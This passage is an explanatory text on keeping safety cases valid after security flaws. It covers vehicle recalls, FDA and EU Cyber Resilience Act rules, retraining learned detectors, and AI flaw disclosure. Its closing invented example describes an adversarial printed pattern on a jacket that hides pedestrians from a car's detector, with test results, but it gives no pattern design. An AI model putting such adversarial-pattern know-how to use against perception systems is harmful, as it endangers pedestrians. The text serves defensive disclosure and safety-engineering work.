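Owners of existing cars waited a year longer for the fix than buyers of new ones, which shows that a manufacturer can correct a flaw in production while leaving it in cars already on the road. The chronology includes no reason for the wait, so the delay is not evidence that re-approval was slow.

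The block on the mobile network took effect within days and required nothing from the owners, but the software update took much longer. According to FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2015), the company mailed USB drives to the owners of about 1.4 million vehicles. FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows that 38% of the vehicles had received the remedy by October 2015, 68% by January 2016 and 99% by July 2017. A safety case that assumed the corrected software was installed would have been wrong for most of these vehicles in the first months.

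FCA US maintained that the flaw was not legally a "defect" and described the recall as a precaution. It pointed out that nobody had reported a real attack, although many of the cars had been on the road for up to three years. Such a record would be useful evidence about an accidental fault, but it is weak evidence about an attack that becomes practical only once somebody has written the code for it.

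NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016) describes 30 complaints and field reports, 26 of them submitted after the magazine article. It reports no confirmed hacking. NHTSA judged that the remedies appeared to work and closed its inquiry, but stated that the closure was not a finding that no safety defect existed.

### Controlled and uncontrolled risk

In its non-binding recommendations, *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) bases how urgently a manufacturer should act on whether the risk to patients is controlled. The manufacturer considers how easily someone could exploit a flaw and how badly this could hurt a patient, given existing protections. If the remaining risk is acceptably low, it is controlled. Otherwise it is uncontrolled. The FDA wants a clear decision even in borderline cases.

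For a controlled risk, the manufacturer can normally release a routine security patch without prior FDA review or a separate report. An uncontrolled risk requires a report, but the FDA does not intend to enforce this requirement if the manufacturer meets four conditions:

- It knows of no deaths or serious injuries connected with the flaw.
- Within 30 days of learning of the flaw, it tells customers, identifies interim protections and plans a remedy.
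- Within 60 days, it fixes the flaw, validates the change and distributes the fix.
- It belongs to an organisation through which companies share information about such flaws.

One of the FDA's examples is an unused communications port left open, much like the Jeep's. The risk is controlled if another feature of the device prevents anyone from installing software remotely through the port, and uncontrolled otherwise. In another example, the manufacturer tells hospitals within 30 days to disconnect a device from their networks and supplies a patch within 60. On that timetable, Jeep owners would have had a fix by about March 2014.

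This approach removes one reason to delay a small security patch. Larger changes may still need review, and the FDA warns that strengthening security can affect other functions. Its main weakness is that manufacturers classify their own risks and have an incentive to call them controlled. An assessor should therefore ask for the reasoning behind each "controlled" classification.

The guidance predates several newer rules. 24x7's *FDA Updates Medical Device Cybersecurity Guidance* reports that manufacturers must now provide an inventory of the device's software components and a plan for handling vulnerabilities after release.

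### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must design these products securely and handle their vulnerabilities throughout a support period. The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities has applied since 11 September 2026. Markovic (2026) confirms in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the EU's reporting website is operating.

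Manufacturers must report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives these deadlines:

- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem
- a fuller notification within 72 hours
- a final report within 14 days of a remedy becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident

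The reports go to a national response team and normally to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also inform affected users. According to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the reporting duty covers older products still on the EU market, and flaws in bought-in components once the manufacturer confirms that its own product is affected.

The Act's reporting duty does not cover a flaw that a researcher has found but nobody has exploited. It also does not cover a flaw that injures people without an attacker, unless the flaw also causes a security incident. The absence of a report under the Act is therefore weak evidence that a product is safe.

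Several kinds of safety-related product have their own rules instead:

| Product | Main EU rules |
|---|---|
| Medical devices | Regulations 2017/745 and 2017/746 |
| Vehicles that need type approval | Regulation 2019/2144, with UN Regulation No 155 on cybersecurity |
| Certified aviation products | Regulation 2018/1139 |
| Marine equipment | Directive 2014/90/EU |

The example car is exempt from the Act, but the vehicle rules require its manufacturer to run a certified system for managing cybersecurity. The Act does apply to a networked safety controller for a chemical plant, because such controllers are not on the list of exemptions.

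Like the FDA, the EU tries not to hold up security patches. An update that only reduces the security risk and leaves the product's purpose unchanged does not normally count as a "substantial modification", which could require a new conformity assessment. A new feature can count as one even if it is released with a security patch, so manufacturers have good reason to release urgent patches separately.

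### Why retraining is not a patch

A programmer corrects the missing length check by adding a few lines of code. Engineers can work out which parts of the program those lines affect and concentrate their tests there. Retraining the pedestrian detector, however, can alter millions of values, many of which contribute to its answer for every image. Training it on extra pictures of people in dark coats at dusk might therefore change how it responds to a child in bright sunshine.

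An average score can hide such changes. Suppose the old detector misses 100 people in 10,000 test encounters and the new one misses 90. The new detector may find 60 of the people the old one missed, but miss 50 whom the old one found. The engineers need to examine those 50 encounters before the release, because the people missed may all be the same kind of pedestrian.

Retraining may also fail to remove the flaw. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell and Ghosh, 2024) distinguishes systematic errors, which better data or training can correct, from design failures, which similar models share and better data cannot fix. Poor detection at dusk is probably a systematic error, so retraining is a sensible remedy, but susceptibility to adversarial patterns is a design failure. Alhajjar and colleagues also warn that vulnerabilities in generative AI can persist from one version of a model to the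 next.

A retrained detector is best treated as a new component, even if it resembles the old one, so it is hard to classify under rules that favour small security patches. For example, the manufacturer of a networked warehouse robot might retrain its person detector to resist an adversarial pattern, which reduces a security risk. But if the robot now misses people who are crouching, the nature of the hazard may have changed, which can make the update a substantial modification under the Cyber Resilience Act.

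### Adelard's template for change

In Adelard's template for adaptation and change, Bloomfield and colleagues divide the claim that a system will stay safe into three smaller claims.

The first is that the agreed changes are adequate. The engineers assess how a change affects the whole system's requirements and hazards. For example, a new detector may need a different guard. They also compare the risk of updating with the risk of not updating, since leaving a critical flaw in place can be more dangerous than applying an imperfect fix.

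The second claim is that the developers implement and deploy the changes correctly. Here the template separates learned components from conventional ones, on the assumption that ordinary engineering processes are adequate for conventional software. After retraining, it calls for regression tests to show that the new version performs at least as well as the old one. Even with these tests, the doubt about unintended behaviour may remain as an unresolved defeater.

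The third claim is that the organisation can keep managing change. It needs to respond immediately to an attack or a component failure, within a development cycle to a security update, and over years to new laws or the product's retirement. Regular reviews check whether assumptions, such as the frequency of a hazard, still hold. The procedure for managing change may also become outdated, so the template requires a way to revise it.

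Several of the template's remedies involve releasing a change to a limited number of systems first. For the illustrative car, this would reveal some problems much better than others. If 10,000 cars each drive 1,000 kilometres in a month, they cover 10 million kilometres. At the permitted rate of one unnecessary braking event per 500,000 kilometres, the manufacturer would expect up to 20 events, and would probably notice if the new software doubled that number. But if each car needs to brake for a pedestrian once every 50 years, the group will have only about 17 such encounters in the month. A rise in missed pedestrians from 1 in 500 to 1 in 100 would almost certainly go unnoticed.

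The different versions also have to work together safely during the roll-out. The template is a good list of what to consider, but it doesn't specify how many tests or cars are enough.

### Reporting flaws in AI

A manufacturer can correct a flaw only after learning of it, but *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a 2025 study of 264 AI vendors, found that 36% had no channel for disclosing flaws. Vendors that have a channel may still not accept a report. Policies that dealt with AI flaws usually accepted reports of adversarial inputs but seldom reports of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

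A report about a learned component is also harder to judge. An overlong message that crashes the update program shows that the program has a flaw. But if someone submits a photograph of a pedestrian whom the detector missed, the manufacturer can answer that the detector is allowed to miss 1% of people. That answer may be correct, or it may be an excuse for ignoring a whole group of pedestrians.

Cattell and Ghosh propose Coordinated Flaw Disclosure to settle such disputes. Developers would state a model's purpose and limits in a public document called a model card, and an adjudication process would determine whether a reported problem is valid. A repeatable way to cause errors could qualify, as could evidence that the model performs badly for a particular group, but a single error within the expected rate normally would not.

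Independent adjudicators would prevent the vendor from being the only judge of its own statistics. They would need access to test data that manufacturers usually keep secret, and they could not decide from statistics alone what error rate is acceptable.

Another difficulty is that the same flaw can affect several companies. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields and that only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and built an open-source form that produces one standard report, which the reporter can send to several developers, coordinators and public registries. The form accepts both safety and security flaws, so the reporter does not have to decide first whether harm requires an attacker.

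The reporting system was designed mainly for general-purpose AI, but it would also suit a pattern that fools the detectors of several car manufacturers. A shared report would be useful even if the CVE Program never gave the pattern an identifier. However, the report would not oblige anyone to act, so its value depends on how many recipients have staff who can investigate.

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, examined how existing disclosure practices need to change for machine learning. It found that patches often fix a vulnerability only partly and can be expensive or reduce performance. Some systems also adapt to each user, so a flaw in one copy may be absent from another. CSET therefore recommends that disclosures emphasise other protections over patches and reach users as well as vendors.

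CSET also wants more reports to include a working example of the attack. Such attacks are often unreliable outside the laboratory, and without an example, defenders may be unable to tell whether their system is affected. For the car, the manufacturer should receive the example first, because anyone could print a published pattern, and a fix may take months to reach every vehicle. Shifting responsibility to users works poorly here, because a driver cannot alter the detector and the pedestrian at risk may not know that the car has one.

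### A report about a new pattern

In this invented example, a university researcher reports that a pattern printed on a jacket hides its wearer from version 3.2 of the car's detector. This version of the car has the radar guard.

The manufacturer confirms receipt on the first day and asks the researcher not to publish the pattern yet. Its engineers put the jacket on a dummy and drive towards it 100 times at up to 50 km/h. The detector misses the dummy in 70 runs, compared with its usual miss rate of 1%. In 4 of those runs, the guard also fails and the car does not request braking in time.

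The engineers then look for the claims this affects. Claim 1 allows one failure in 500 encounters with pedestrians. The rate for people in the jacket is about 20 times higher, but claim 1 is probably still true because it is an average over ordinary traffic, in which almost nobody wears the jacket. The problem is that the case has no claim about somebody hiding a pedestrian on purpose, so the engineers record a defeater against the step from claim 1 to the conclusion that the car is acceptably safe. They also mark claim 3, that the test encounters match real roads, for review in case a clothing company starts selling the pattern.

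Switching off the emergency braking would be a bad interim limit because it would remove protection from every pedestrian to address a problem with one jacket. The manufacturer instead reminds drivers that the system can miss people, without describing the jacket's pattern, and checks recordings from the cars for signs that someone is using the pattern.

The team first tries retraining. Version 3.3 of the detector finds the dummy in 95 of 100 runs, but the security team needs only two days to design another pattern that hides it in 55. Version 3.3 also misses 30 people whom version 3.2 found in ordinary test encounters. The team therefore keeps version 3.2 and changes one threshold in the guard so that it responds to weaker echoes from the radar, which printed ink does not affect.

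To re-verify the car, the engineers repeat the 10,000 test encounters with the detector switched off, which simulates a pattern that defeats it every time. The guard now fails in 150 encounters, down from 500 before the change. With the detector on, the detector and the guard both fail in 9 encounters, down from 12. A more sensitive guard might brake for metal drain covers, so the engineers also run it on the radar recordings they kept from the earlier 1.5 million kilometres of driving, and it makes no unnecessary braking requests.

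The manufacturer releases the new guard to 10,000 cars and then to the rest, and reissues the case:

- Claim 1 stays the same.
- Claim 2, about joint failures of the detector and the guard, stays the same, with the 9 failures in 10,000 encounters as its evidence.
- Claim 3 now has a condition: the manufacturer reviews it if the guard has to brake for people the detector missed more often than in the tests.
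- Claim 4, that the car contains the tested guard, needs a new comparison of the installed program.
- Claim 5, about unnecessary braking, stays the same, with the replayed recordings added to its evidence.
- Claim 6 is new: if a printed pattern completely hides a pedestrian from the detector, the car still requests braking in time in at least 98% of encounters at up to 50 km/h. Evidence: the tests with the detector switched off.

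Claim 6 also covers printed patterns that nobody has designed yet, something retraining could not have achieved. It does not cover clothing that absorbs radar, and it allows ten times as many failures as claim 1. A named person at the manufacturer has to accept this residual risk and record the reasons. The detector's entry in the list of weaknesses stays open because version 3.2 still cannot detect a person wearing the jacket. Until every car has the new guard, the case must also include the number of cars still running the old one.
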